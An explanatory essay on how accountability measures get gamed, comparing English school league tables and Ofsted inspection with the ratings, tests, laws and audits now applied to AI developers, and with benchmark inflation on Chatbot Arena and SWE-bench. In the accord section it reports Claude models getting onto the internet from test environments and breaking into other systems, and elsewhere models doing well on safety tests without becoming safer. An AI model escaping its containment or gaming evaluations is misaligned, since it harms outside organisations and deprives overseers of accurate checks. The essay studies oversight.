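In 2016 the government began comparing secondary schools mainly by Progress 8, which compares a pupil's Attainment 8 results with those of pupils who had similar scores at age 11. Attainment 8 has ten slots, with two each for English and maths, three for other academic subjects, and three "open" slots for any other approved qualification. A school's Progress 8 score is the average difference per slot, measured in grades.

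The ECDL was an approved qualification and counted as much as a GCSE, although it took few hours to teach. Schools Week's *Government drops fast track ECDL qualification from league tables* reports that pupils who took it averaged the equivalent of an A in it and below a C across their GCSEs. In 2017 an A was worth 7 points and a C 4, so replacing a C with an A in one of the ten slots raised a pupil's Progress 8 score by 0.3.

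Schools noticed. The number of certificates rose by 123% in a single year, Tes reported, and by 2017 it had reached 150,000, equal to more than a quarter of all pupils taking GCSEs. Ofsted's *Vocational qualifications, Progress 8 and 'gaming'* (2018) cites research showing that 2,240 schools used the ECDL that year and that 209 of them entered more than 95% of their pupils. These are the average scores of schools with very high entries:

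| Part of Progress 8 | Slots | Score |
|---|---|---|
| English | 2 | −0.09 |
| Maths | 2 | +0.01 |
| Other academic subjects | 3 | −0.06 |
| Open | 3 | +0.88 |
| Overall | 10 | +0.23 |

The open slots added 0.26 to the overall score, and everything else subtracted 0.03. These schools' overall scores were well above average, but their pupils were doing slightly worse than similar pupils elsewhere in English and the academic subjects.

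The government announced in March 2017 that the ECDL would stop counting towards Progress 8 from 2018. At schools that had entered at least 90% of their pupils, the average score fell from 0.20 to −0.04, according to Schools Week's *Progress 8 scores plummet at schools that used controversial ECDL qualification*. The 0.24 drop is close to what we would expect from the arithmetic. Scores at some academy trusts fell by 0.38 to 0.48, and FFT Education Datalab's *Some MATs look to have been hit hard by the withdrawal* (2018) attributes perhaps half of this to the ECDL.

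Progress 8 compares pupils with one another, so a rise in some schools' scores must lower the scores of others. If a head refused to use the ECDL, the school would have fallen in the tables even though its pupils were learning as much as ever. As FFT Education Datalab points out, other schools unsurprisingly followed once a few had found the advantage.

Some people saw no harm in it. Tes' *Ofsted to penalise schools for ‘gaming’ league tables* reports that heads had been advised to enter whole year groups for such qualifications. An organiser at PiXL, a network that helps schools raise their results, asked who "loses out if kids get listed qualifications and headteachers keep their jobs". Sean Harford, then Ofsted's national director for education, answered that it depends on whether the qualification is right for the pupil. The organiser was partly right. The course was short and useful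 to some pupils, so the practice probably distorted the league tables more than it harmed pupils, which fits Goodhart's law better than Campbell's.

The incentive remained after the loophole was closed. When the number of ECDL certificates fell sharply in 2018, a rise in computing qualifications from another provider, The Learning Machine, partly offset the drop, according to an official release that FE News reprinted.

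### From exam results to the curriculum

Schools entered pupils for the European Computer Driving Licence (ECDL) in response to government league tables, not Ofsted's framework, but at the time the two pushed schools in the same direction. Amanda Spielman, then chief inspector, conceded in 2018 that Ofsted had put too much weight on exam results.

Schools had also been stretching their GCSE courses from two years to three, so pupils chose their subjects a year early. Tes' *Pupils losing out as schools prepare for GCSE early, says Ofsted* (2017) reports Ofsted's finding that some pupils did not study history, geography or a language after the age of 12 or 13. Estimates of how many schools started GCSEs early vary widely. Schools Week's *Half of schools start GCSEs in year 9, NFER survey suggests* cites a government survey in which 35% of schools started every subject early. Tes' *Investigation*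 gives a figure of about three-quarters, which probably includes schools that started only some subjects early.

Spielman's remedy was to make deliberate use of schools' teaching to the framework. From September 2019, Ofsted would drop its separate grade for results and judge the "quality of education", including what a school taught and how. In Tes' *Ofsted’s ‘shot across the bows’ for schools gaming the system* (2018), she said that schools getting good results in the wrong way should think about changing before an inspector visited. She announced the change almost a year before it took effect, so schools had time to adapt.

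Schools Week's *The Ofsted effect* describes schools that dropped three-year GCSEs around the time the framework arrived. Inspectors praised Merrill Academy in Derby, which had been graded inadequate that April, for moving most subjects back to a two-year GCSE course. They also praised the Prescot School near Liverpool for ending early entry to GCSEs. The head of Prescot's trust said its schools had decided on this the year before, to give pupils a broader curriculum, and were pleased to find the framework supported it. So the timing alone doesn't prove that Ofsted caused the change.

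Ofsted insisted that it was not telling schools how to organise their timetables. Harford (2020), in *Making curriculum decisions in the best interests of children*, called it a misconception that Ofsted had a fixed view against a shortened lower-school curriculum. But that same week, Allen-Kinross, in *Harford on shortened key stage 3*, found that inspectors appeared to disapprove of it in newly published reports. A head would sensibly give those reports more weight than Harford's blog post because they show what happened to real schools, so a pattern of grades can effectively rule out a choice that official guidance allows.

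In the Historical Association's *HA Report on 2019 Survey of History in English Secondary Schools*, history teachers from about half of state schools said that the new framework had considerably or profoundly affected how they planned lessons for 11- to 14-year-olds. Three-quarters of state school teachers viewed it positively. Yet the share of schools with a three-year lower-school course was about 57%, much the same as in 2017 and 2018. The survey may have come too early to catch a larger shift, because schools can change planning documents in a term but need at least a year to change a timetable, which affects staffing. Many schools may also have learned to describe their curriculum differently before they changed it.

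In 2024, Ofsted revisited 20 of the 64 schools it had studied in 2018 to find out whether their curriculums had improved. Ofsted's *To what extent has curriculum quality changed in schools* (2025) concludes that they had, mainly because of school leaders and staff but partly because of the framework. Adrian Gray, a former senior HMI, called the evaluation "entirely inadequate" in Schools Week's *Ofsted claims inspections improved curriculum based on just 20 school visits*. Ofsted acknowledged that the sample was small but described the evidence as compelling.

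Besides the problem with its sample size, the study had no comparison group, and Ofsted's own inspectors assessed schools against Ofsted's idea of a good curriculum. Schools that had spent five years adapting to that idea would score better whether or not their pupils knew more. So although the study is good evidence that schools moved towards the framework, it is weak evidence that they improved.

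The change also moved the burden of inspection within schools. Inspectors stopped looking at internal data on pupils' progress, a change teachers had said would cut unnecessary work. Instead, they began "deep dives" into individual subjects, in which they questioned the teacher in charge of each subject. Chris Jones reports in *Evaluating the education inspection framework* (2021) that many heads of subject were more involved in inspections than before. This was hardest on small schools, where one teacher may lead several subjects. In Ofsted's *Summary of findings from our education inspection framework implementation review* (2025), inspectors also said deep dives were more difficult in small schools.

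### What has changed since November 2025?

Ofsted dropped deep dives when it introduced report cards. School leaders welcomed this in trials at 115 schools, according to Ofsted's *Our renewed inspection framework* (2025). If schools continue to prepare for what inspectors examine, they will now spend less time preparing heads of subject for questioning and more on whatever the new toolkit emphasises.

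No one seems to have published a study of whether Ofsted's current framework changes what schools do all year. The main evidence so far is a survey by the research agency IFF of leaders inspected between January and April 2026. Ofsted (2026) reports that more than six in ten said the inspection would help them improve, and that 55% found the workload manageable while 27% did not. Richards and Norris, in *An Alternative Interim Report on School Inspection*, point out that only 253 of the responses came from schools. The other 441 came mostly from nurseries and other early years providers. Leaders' opinions of a recent inspection also don't show what their schools do differently during the rest of the year.

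Under the toolkit, a school must meet every standard to get a grade, so it gains little by excelling at one and neglecting another. This should make schools less likely to focus on only a few of the listed standards, but more likely to put the list as a whole ahead of work it doesn't cover.

Inclusion now has its own grade, so schools have a reason to appoint people to take charge of it. Ofsted's *What you need to know about the September 2026 updates to education* (2026) explains that Ofsted added the phrase "leaders who have an inclusion role" to its materials in June 2026 to remind inspectors that responsibility extends beyond the special needs coordinator. Researchers could count advertisements for inclusion leads before and after that date, then check whether pupils at schools with the new posts get more help. If there are more posts but pupils get no more help, schools are following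 the framework's wording without achieving its purpose.

### How narrowing and better results can go together

About half of headteachers in England reported narrowing or refocusing at their schools, yet test scores rose at schools that failed an inspection. A small model shows how both can be true.

In this model, a school has one unit of effort. It spends *a* on work that inspectors grade and *b* on work that they don't, so *a* + *b* = 1. True quality is 2√(*ab*), based on the assumptions that the two kinds of work are equally important and that each is worth little without the other. Quality is 1 if the school splits its effort evenly and 0 if it ignores either kind.

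The head cares about both quality and the grade, and so maximises *s·a* + 2√(*ab*), where *s* is the pressure to get a good grade. The maximum is at *a* = ½ + *s*/(2√(*s*² + 4)), where quality is 2/√(*s*² + 4).

| Pressure (*s*) | Graded work (*a*) | Ungraded work (*b*) | Quality | Extra effort needed to restore quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | none |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.89 | 12% |
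| 2 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.71 | 41% |

When pressure rises from 0 to 2, graded work goes up by 71% and quality falls by 29%, even though the head gives quality exactly as much weight as before. An inspector who saw only the graded work would report a large improvement.

But pressure may also make people work harder. If total effort rises by some percentage and the split stays the same, quality rises by the same percentage. Moderate pressure (*s* = 1) therefore raises overall quality if it increases effort by more than about 12%, and strong pressure (*s* = 2) if it increases effort by more than about 41%. With 41% more effort under strong pressure, overall quality is unchanged, but ungraded work gets only 0.21 units of effort, compared with 0.50 under no pressure, so a child who loves music is worse off.

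This may be why the measured gains come from schools that failed. Some of them probably had effort to spare, so a shock could make them work much harder. Some may also have been neglecting the graded work. A school that puts 0.2 of its effort into graded work and 0.8 into the rest has a quality of 0.8, and moderate pressure that moves the split to 0.72 and 0.28 raises quality to 0.89 with no extra effort. A good school whose staff already work long hours has less to gain from either change, and more pressure mostly shifts their time between tasks.

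The one comparison of countries that looked at both benefits and side effects is consistent with this. Ehren, Gustafsson and colleagues (2015), in *Comparing effects and side effects of different school inspection systems across Europe*, analysed survey answers from 2,239 heads in six countries, the ones in Jones and colleagues' survey except Switzerland. Heads reported the most improvement where inspectorates made extra visits to some schools beyond the regular ones, looked at both teaching and results, and published a report on each school. Where inspections were targeted in this way, heads also reported more narrowing and more discouragement of new teaching methods. Because the study relied on heads' reports of improvement, it cannot show that pupils learned more.

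In the model, if all schools face the same pressure and respond in the same way, those that put in more total effort will have both more graded work and higher quality. Grades will then rank schools correctly, even though every school has narrowed what it does. But if schools respond differently, the ranking can be wrong, and parents who go by the grade can choose the worse school. With equal effort, a head who cares a great deal about grades (*s* = 2) scores 0.85 on graded work and runs a school of quality 0.71, while one who ignores grades scores 0.50 and runs a school of quality 1.

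All these numbers depend on a formula chosen for simplicity, and nobody can work out the real values of *s* or the extra effort from test scores alone. To separate extra effort from time taken out of other subjects, researchers would have to test pupils in subjects that inspectors and league tables mostly ignore, at both schools that had just failed and schools that had just passed. The results would have to stay out of the league tables, or schools would start preparing for that test too.

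## Who inspects and rates AI developers now?

Ofsted can enter any state school in England, grades them all against one framework and publishes the results. No AI developer faces all of that. Charities, government testers, state laws and voluntary promises each supply part of it. They are easiest to compare by who requires the examination, what access the examiner has, what standard it uses, what it publishes, and what happens to a developer that does badly.

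### Grades from outside the companies

The best-known public rating comes from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Nobody requires the rating, and companies don't have to cooperate. The fourth edition of the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies from A+ to F on 37 indicators in six domains, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. The institute collected evidence up to 3 June from published documents, benchmark results and a questionnaire sent to the companies. Seven outside experts then graded each domain, deciding for themselves how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

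These are the overall results of the last three editions. The numbers are averages on the American scale, where a C is worth 2.0 and a B 3.0.

| Company | Summer 2025 | December 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C− (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
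| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D− (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | D− (0.98) | D− (0.87) |
| xAI | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | not graded | not graded | F (0.33) |

Because the institute rounds every score down to the next letter, a small change in score can change a developer's grade while a larger one leaves it the same. A C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI lost its C+ in 2026 when its score fell by just 0.03, while Alibaba Cloud kept its D− despite a fall of 0.11. Over the whole year, OpenAI's score rose by 0.18, but it started and ended with a C.

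Even the larger changes in grade are hard to interpret because the institute keeps the experts' individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much they disagreed. If their scores for a company had a standard deviation of 0.5, or about one and a half steps on the letter scale, the average of seven scores would have a standard error of about 0.19 (0.5/√7), and OpenAI's drop would be too small to distinguish from chance. xAI's fall of 0.52 would be harder to attribute to chance. DeepSeek went from F to D and back within a year. Its practices may have improved and then collapsed, but a change of reviewers could produce the same swing, and the 2026 edition also added two indicators, on military use and on how companies handle safety incidents. Publishing the seven sets of grades without names would be easy and would resolve much of this uncertainty.

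The index also has a validity problem. The five companies that answered the questionnaire took the top five places. Safer companies may be more open, but answering the questionnaire is also one of the indicators, and it lets a company supply evidence that is missing for companies that don't answer. Another indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. A developer with good safety practices but a different view of policy would lose marks on that indicator. The grades therefore measure a mixture of safety, openness and agreement with the institute, and they are still useful as long as readers know this.

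SaferAI, a nonprofit based in Paris, has a narrower focus and grades the text of the safety frameworks that developers publish. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores twelve of them on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in other dangerous industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. Scores ran from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would reach only 52%. This is probably both because the whole industry is well behind and because some criteria require things that nobody yet knows how to do for AI, such as quantifying the acceptable risk of a catastrophe.

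Fixed criteria and weights should make SaferAI's scores easier to reproduce than the index's grades. But the scores show less about how a company behaves, since it can write an excellent framework and ignore it. Grading a school on its written behaviour policy would have the same drawback. The two ratings are also not fully independent, because the index uses SaferAI's four headings for its own safety frameworks domain.

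A low mark in either rating has no formal consequence. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all failed the 2026 index and could carry on as before. But the institute gives each company a list of recommendations, and bad publicity may persuade some of them to act.

### Testing by governments

Britain's AI Security Institute gets access that the public lacks, but only when a developer agrees. It tests models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, sometimes before release. The institute designs its own tests, but the developer has a large say in which version it hands over, when, and for how long. In 2024 the institute and its American counterpart published joint reports on two models they had tested before release, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The reports described what the models could do, but gave no grade and made no recommendation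 about release. The institute has no power to block a release.

The inspection powers that British ministers proposed in October would make access a legal requirement, but they would not by themselves set a standard for inspecting developers.

Testing in the United States is voluntary too. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*, a blog post by Goryachev (2026), describes a framework that officials reviewed with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in August. Companies can submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before release. The framework includes a classified threshold, so outsiders cannot know the whole standard.

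The American government can still act against a model. According to the Future of Life Institute, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered its suspension within days under export-control rules, citing national security. Ofsted has no comparable power over schools. But export control is not a safety standard, and other developers could learn little from the order about how to avoid a similar one.

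### A proposal for full audits

Governments mostly test models, which is a bit like judging a school by its pupils' exam results. An audit would also examine how the company is run. The most detailed plan for such audits, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026), calls for private auditors with deep access to confidential information. Miles Brundage, who once led policy research at OpenAI, now runs AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes these audits. Several co-authors work for organisations that test AI models or certify products, and those organisations would get more work if such audits were widely adopted.

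Their starting point is that most outside assessments today rely on public information and public products. A developer that offers more access usually does so under a one-off contract whose terms the public rarely sees, and it can influence the timing, scope and what the assessors publish, so readers of a favourable assessment can't tell whether someone softened or withheld unfavourable findings.

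The proposed audits would cover four kinds of risk:

- People misuse a model, for example to carry out cyberattacks.
- A model behaves in ways that its developer did not intend.
- Someone steals a model or its users' data.
- Harm emerges from how people use AI, such as addiction or encouragement of self-harm.

For each of these, auditors would check whether the company's claims are true and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally, because a model can do harm without being released. An auditor who tested only the released product would miss, for instance, a more powerful model the company's engineers were already using with weaker safeguards.

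Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels to distinguish audits by depth. At level 1, which they describe as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one particular system. At level 2, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's word and look more broadly at risks across the organisation. At level 3 they would take still less on trust, and at level 4 they could rule out any deception serious enough to change their conclusions. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

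These levels describe how much an audit could have found and are not grades, so a company could do terribly in a level 2 audit. Ofsted falls short of level 4 on this scale. Its inspectors had a legal right to see records and question staff at Holland Park School in 2020, but the school still misled them.

Auditors would need to interview staff and see model internals, training processes, governance records and how the company divides up its computing power. Developers have good reasons to worry about leaks, so the proposal suggests showing the most sensitive material to only a few auditors, on site and under strict confidentiality agreements. Another suggestion is to have an AI system summarise material too sensitive for any auditor to read, though a company that controlled the summariser would control part of the evidence.

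Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to state the assumptions it depends on and to expire when those assumptions stop being true. A school changes slowly enough for a four-year-old grade to mean something, but an audit of an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, when the developer adjusts the model or the software around it. Slow-moving matters such as governance would get a periodic deep review, a new release or serious incident would trigger an extra one, and automated checks would run continuously. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, so the tools may not be good enough even for this plan.

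The hardest part is keeping auditors independent of the companies that pay them. Under the proposal, auditors would disclose their financial relationships, and standard contract terms would stop developers from shopping around for a lenient firm. People moving between auditing and industry in either direction would have to wait before starting their new job. Ofsted would not meet this requirement, because many of its contracted inspectors also work in schools. The proposal also calls for urgent work on other ways to pay for audits but doesn't choose one.

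Someone would have to check the auditors as well. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that has overseen the accountants of American listed companies since the Enron scandal. The government would give final approval to its standards, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Ofsted has a simpler system in which it moderates its own inspectors' work, but as a single inspectorate it does not compete for customers who might prefer a more lenient verdict.

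The public would get a summary or a redacted report, while the full version would go to the company's board and executives and sometimes to regulators. The plan includes no published grade and no penalty for doing badly. It relies on customers, investors, insurers and government purchasers to demand audits and act on them. The equivalent for schools would be to drop academy orders and rely on parents to act on the grades, which would be risky because grades are so out of date by the time parents use them. Insurers and government departments may be better placed than parents to react, since they can renegotiate every year.

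### State laws in America

Three American states have passed laws for the largest developers: California in September 2025, New York in December 2025 and Illinois in July 2026. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, all three laws require developers to publish a safety framework and transparency reports, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers.

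California's SB 53, in force since January, lets AI companies design their own safeguards, requires them to disclose evidence about those safeguards, and gives officials a role in verifying the claims. According to *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), the law takes this approach because AI changes so fast that detailed rules might be wrong, but waiting could leave people exposed. So far, verification is less developed than disclosure. SB 53 does not send inspectors into companies or require them to hire an auditor, and the report concludes that California still has to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. A large developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million.

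New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows much the same pattern, with a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that the legislature first passed an audit requirement similar to the one in Illinois, but that it was dropped during months of negotiations under heavy industry influence.

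Illinois kept the audit requirement. Under SB 315, a developer that earned more than $500 million in the previous year must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028. The auditor must report on whether the developer complies with the law's section on safety frameworks, and must make recommendations (DLA Piper, 2026). The law also sets rules for the auditor's access and for publishing results (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*). OpenAI endorsed the bill.

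The auditor will mainly check whether a developer does what its own framework promises. A company that promised to have an outside laboratory test whether each new model could help with biological weapons would break its framework if it skipped the laboratory once because a launch was running late. Another company that promised to consider outside testing where appropriate, considered it, and decided against it would still comply, despite testing far less. A list of required topics, from cybersecurity to the risks of internal use, keeps a framework from being empty but doesn't set a minimum level of safety for each topic.

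Developers already have other reasons to promise less. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached danger limits, in some cases because competitors might not pause. An annual audit against the document containing a developer's pledges gives it another reason to promise less. The audit may also make the developer more likely to keep its remaining promises, because it has to keep better records and can't quietly forget them if it expects an auditor to check.

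The fines are small. Latham & Watkins put the maximum at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. Those fines equal 0.2% and 0.6% of annual revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue, and a far smaller share for the market leaders. A bad audit could easily do more harm by damaging a developer's reputation, if the published version is clear enough for people to notice the bad result.

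Oddly, the state that requires audits is not one of the states developing rules on who may call themselves an auditor. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that supports such laws, reports that California enacted two measures this year. One asks a state agency to convene groups to set standards for AI auditors, and the other creates a public register and bans unregistered firms from offering audits. The article also reports that Virginia has asked a commission to recommend a licensing system.

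### The European code of practice

European Union law comes closest to giving a public body Ofsted's right of access. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report incidents. A code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

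The code commits signatories to having qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models. A developer can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer has looked for suitable evaluators and found none. The second exception could matter a great deal while there are so few suitable evaluators.

The European Commission's AI Office can demand documents and, in some circumstances, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, with access that may extend to source code. Under the Act, the Commission can enforce these duties from 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. For a developer with a turnover of $10 billion, the maximum fine is $300 million, a hundred times the highest fine in Illinois.

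The EU has nothing like a report card. Signatories send their detailed safety reports to the AI Office, and the public gets summaries at most. Each company still writes its own framework, although the code's requirements for what goes into it are much more detailed than those in the American laws.

### The White House accord

The newest arrangement may be the first to produce audits. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed a two-page accord on the safety of frontier models. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company should have controls that monitor what its models can do and stop them from breaking into other systems, and an internal team that checks those controls. An outside auditor or evaluator should assess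 whether the controls work, and an independent committee of the board should receive everyone's reports and see that the company fixes problems.

Anthropic had already reported four cases in which its Claude models got onto the internet from a test environment and broke into other organisations' systems. OpenAI and Meta had disclosed test incidents of their own.

The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. It originally had no deadlines, but on 3 December the companies agreed some with the government's AI task force, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports:

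| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Set the minimum standards that the controls must meet |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have an independent board committee check compliance with the accord |

The order of the deadlines is a little strange. Companies are to hire their auditors a month before the standards for the controls are due, so an auditor may sign a contract without knowing which standards it will apply. The board committees are then supposed to review compliance by the end of January, when an auditor hired in late December will hardly have started. The audit itself has no deadline. Still, a few weeks' confusion at the beginning would do no harm if serious audits followed.

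Whether they do will depend on who the companies hire. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could hire a demanding auditor with wide access while another asks a firm that helped design its controls to check a few of them, and both would have kept their promise. Desai runs a company that sells AI assurance and so has an interest in rules that favour accredited firms, but the accord does leave these points undefined. It also doesn't require anyone to publish the auditors' findings, and a company that does badly answers only to its own board.

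The task force has taken a harder tone than the accord. In October it told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The signatories have agreed to keep meeting to develop common standards. The accord also says that its measures might eventually become law, which could turn it into something closer to inspection.

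### How they compare with Ofsted

No existing arrangement combines a legal right of access, a common standard and published grades. The two that publish grades have no inside access. Illinois and the EU provide for access by law, but neither will publish grades that let outsiders rank developers.

| Arrangement | Who requires it | Legal right to inside access? | Common standard? | Published grades? | After a bad result |
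|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ofsted | Parliament | Yes | Yes | Yes | Return visits; the worst schools can get new management |
| AI Safety Index | Nobody | No | Partly: shared indicators, but reviewers choose the weights | Yes | Publicity |
| SaferAI's scores | Nobody | No | Yes, for written frameworks only | Yes | Publicity |
| UK AI Security Institute | Nobody | No, though ministers have proposed powers | Its own tests | No | Nothing binding |
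| *Frontier AI Auditing* (proposal) | Nobody yet | No, access by agreement | Proposed | No | Pressure from boards, customers and insurers |
| California's SB 53 | State law | No | No, each developer's own framework | No | Fines of up to $1 million |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | State law | No | No, each developer's own framework | No | Fines, up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | State law | Yes, for an auditor the developer hires | No, each developer's own framework | No | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
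| EU AI Act and code of practice | EU law; the code is optional | Yes, for the AI Office | Partly: a shared code, but separate frameworks | No | Fines of up to 3% of turnover; restriction or recall of a model |
| White House accord | Nobody | No | Not yet | No | Review by the company's own board |

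## Have AI developers or their models already performed to the test?

None of these arrangements has existed long enough to have a record of gaming like that of English schools since 1993. But AI developers have published test scores for years, and some have studied how their own models behave when tested. The evidence on whether companies write documents to please raters is weak. There is much stronger evidence that test scores have been inflated and that some models learned to do well on a safety test without becoming safer in general.

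### Do companies write for the raters?

A company could game a rating by adding high-scoring paragraphs to its safety framework without changing the testing behind them. Nobody appears to have documented a clear case of this.

The AI Safety Index doesn't reveal a case of a developer performing to the test. xAI published the final version of its framework in August 2025, between two editions of the index, and its score fell slightly. DeepSeek and Z.ai, whose scores rose most in the December edition, had lost much of their gains by the following summer. The scores are too noisy to show whether paperwork alone can raise a grade.

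Companies have an incentive to perform to the test. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models scores developers on transparency item by item. In its *Google Transparency Report*, Google earned a point for disclosing the name of its web crawler and how website owners can opt out. This disclosure takes almost no effort, and the point doesn't depend on whether the crawler respects the opt-out.

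A developer's motives are hard to infer from its safety reports. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on independent outside testing for each of three misuse risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A company could include these sections to please raters or because it wanted outsiders to find its mistakes.

Some disclosures do not look like attempts to earn a better grade. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models (those that act against their developer's intentions) from "very low" to "low". Anthropic said the reason was its models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. The incidents in those tests were already public, though, so leaving the estimate unchanged would have looked odd.

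Changes in commitments are better documented, because anyone can compare the old text with the new. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework that lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Four leading developers have weakened or dropped pledges to pause. These revisions were deliberate, but they were not made to improve appearances, since a company that cared only about appearances would keep the promise on paper and quietly ignore it.

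A company can also leave a subject out of its public promises. Cheng (2026) points out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap currently has no goal for alignment, the work of making models behave as intended. This doesn't mean Anthropic has stopped the work, because the roadmap covers only some of its priorities, but outsiders can't hold the company to a goal it hasn't published.

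Schools have no close counterpart to this. A headteacher who finds one of Ofsted's standards too demanding can complain but can't change the inspection toolkit.

### Many attempts, one published score

The evidence is clearer for test scores. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and the votes determine a ranking. When Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised an Arena score that put the model second, but the score came from an experimental version tuned for conversation. The version Meta released for public download ranked 32nd.

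Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena before launching Llama 4. They argued that a few large developers could try many versions and reveal only the best result. Selecting the best result inflates the reported score even when the variants are equally good. If luck in the voting gives each score a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest-scoring of 27 identical models will score about 20 points too high on average.

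The site's operators disputed the criticism, saying that they publish a score only for the model a developer releases. If that score comes from fresh votes, luck in earlier voting doesn't inflate it. But a developer can still pick the variant that voters like best, and voters may prefer a charming answer to a correct one. The operators had already conceded after the Llama launch that Meta should have made the customisation clearer, and had tightened their rules.

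Some English schools used to do something similar by entering pupils for the same GCSE several times. In 2013 the government decided that league tables would count only the first attempt. The comparison is imperfect because a resit tests the same pupil, whereas people who downloaded Maverick got a different model from the one that earned the score. Meta plainly intended to score well, but it is less clear whether it intended to mislead, because its announcement called the high-scoring version experimental.

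### The coding test whose answers were public

Scores can also become inflated without anyone planning it. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI put together in 2024, consists of 500 real bugs from open-source software projects. A model reads a description of each bug and writes a fix, which must pass tests the model can't see. Developers widely used the benchmark to advertise their models. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark, and urged others to do the same.

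One reason was that many problems were unfair. OpenAI had engineers re-examine 138 problems that its o3 model could not solve reliably, and 59.4% of them had serious flaws. Some hidden tests, for example, required a function with a particular name that the instructions never mentioned. That makes about 82 flawed problems, or at least 16% of the 500 in the test. *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the test itself, gives an earlier estimate that 5% to 10% of the problems were flawed and now labels the test "Flawed".

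GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered unfair and almost impossible, probably because it had seen the answers before. In one of them, the model's written reasoning mentioned a detail from a later release of the software, which was exactly what the hidden test required. OpenAI then probed one of its own models and one each from Anthropic and Google, and each could reproduce the official fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks.

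OpenAI compares this to giving students the questions and answers before an exam. The effect is similar, but OpenAI's audit contains no evidence that anyone added the answers to the training data on purpose. AI developers train on enormous amounts of public code, and the answers were in that code because the test's creators had taken the problems from it. Still, developers had known since 2023 where the problems came from, so failing to filter them out was at least careless.

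A pass could also mean less than it seemed. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the software projects in SWE-bench reviewed fixes that had passed the automatic tests, and would have rejected many of them. The three projects supply only 19% of the benchmark's problems, but the reviewers were the people who would have to approve such a fix in practice.

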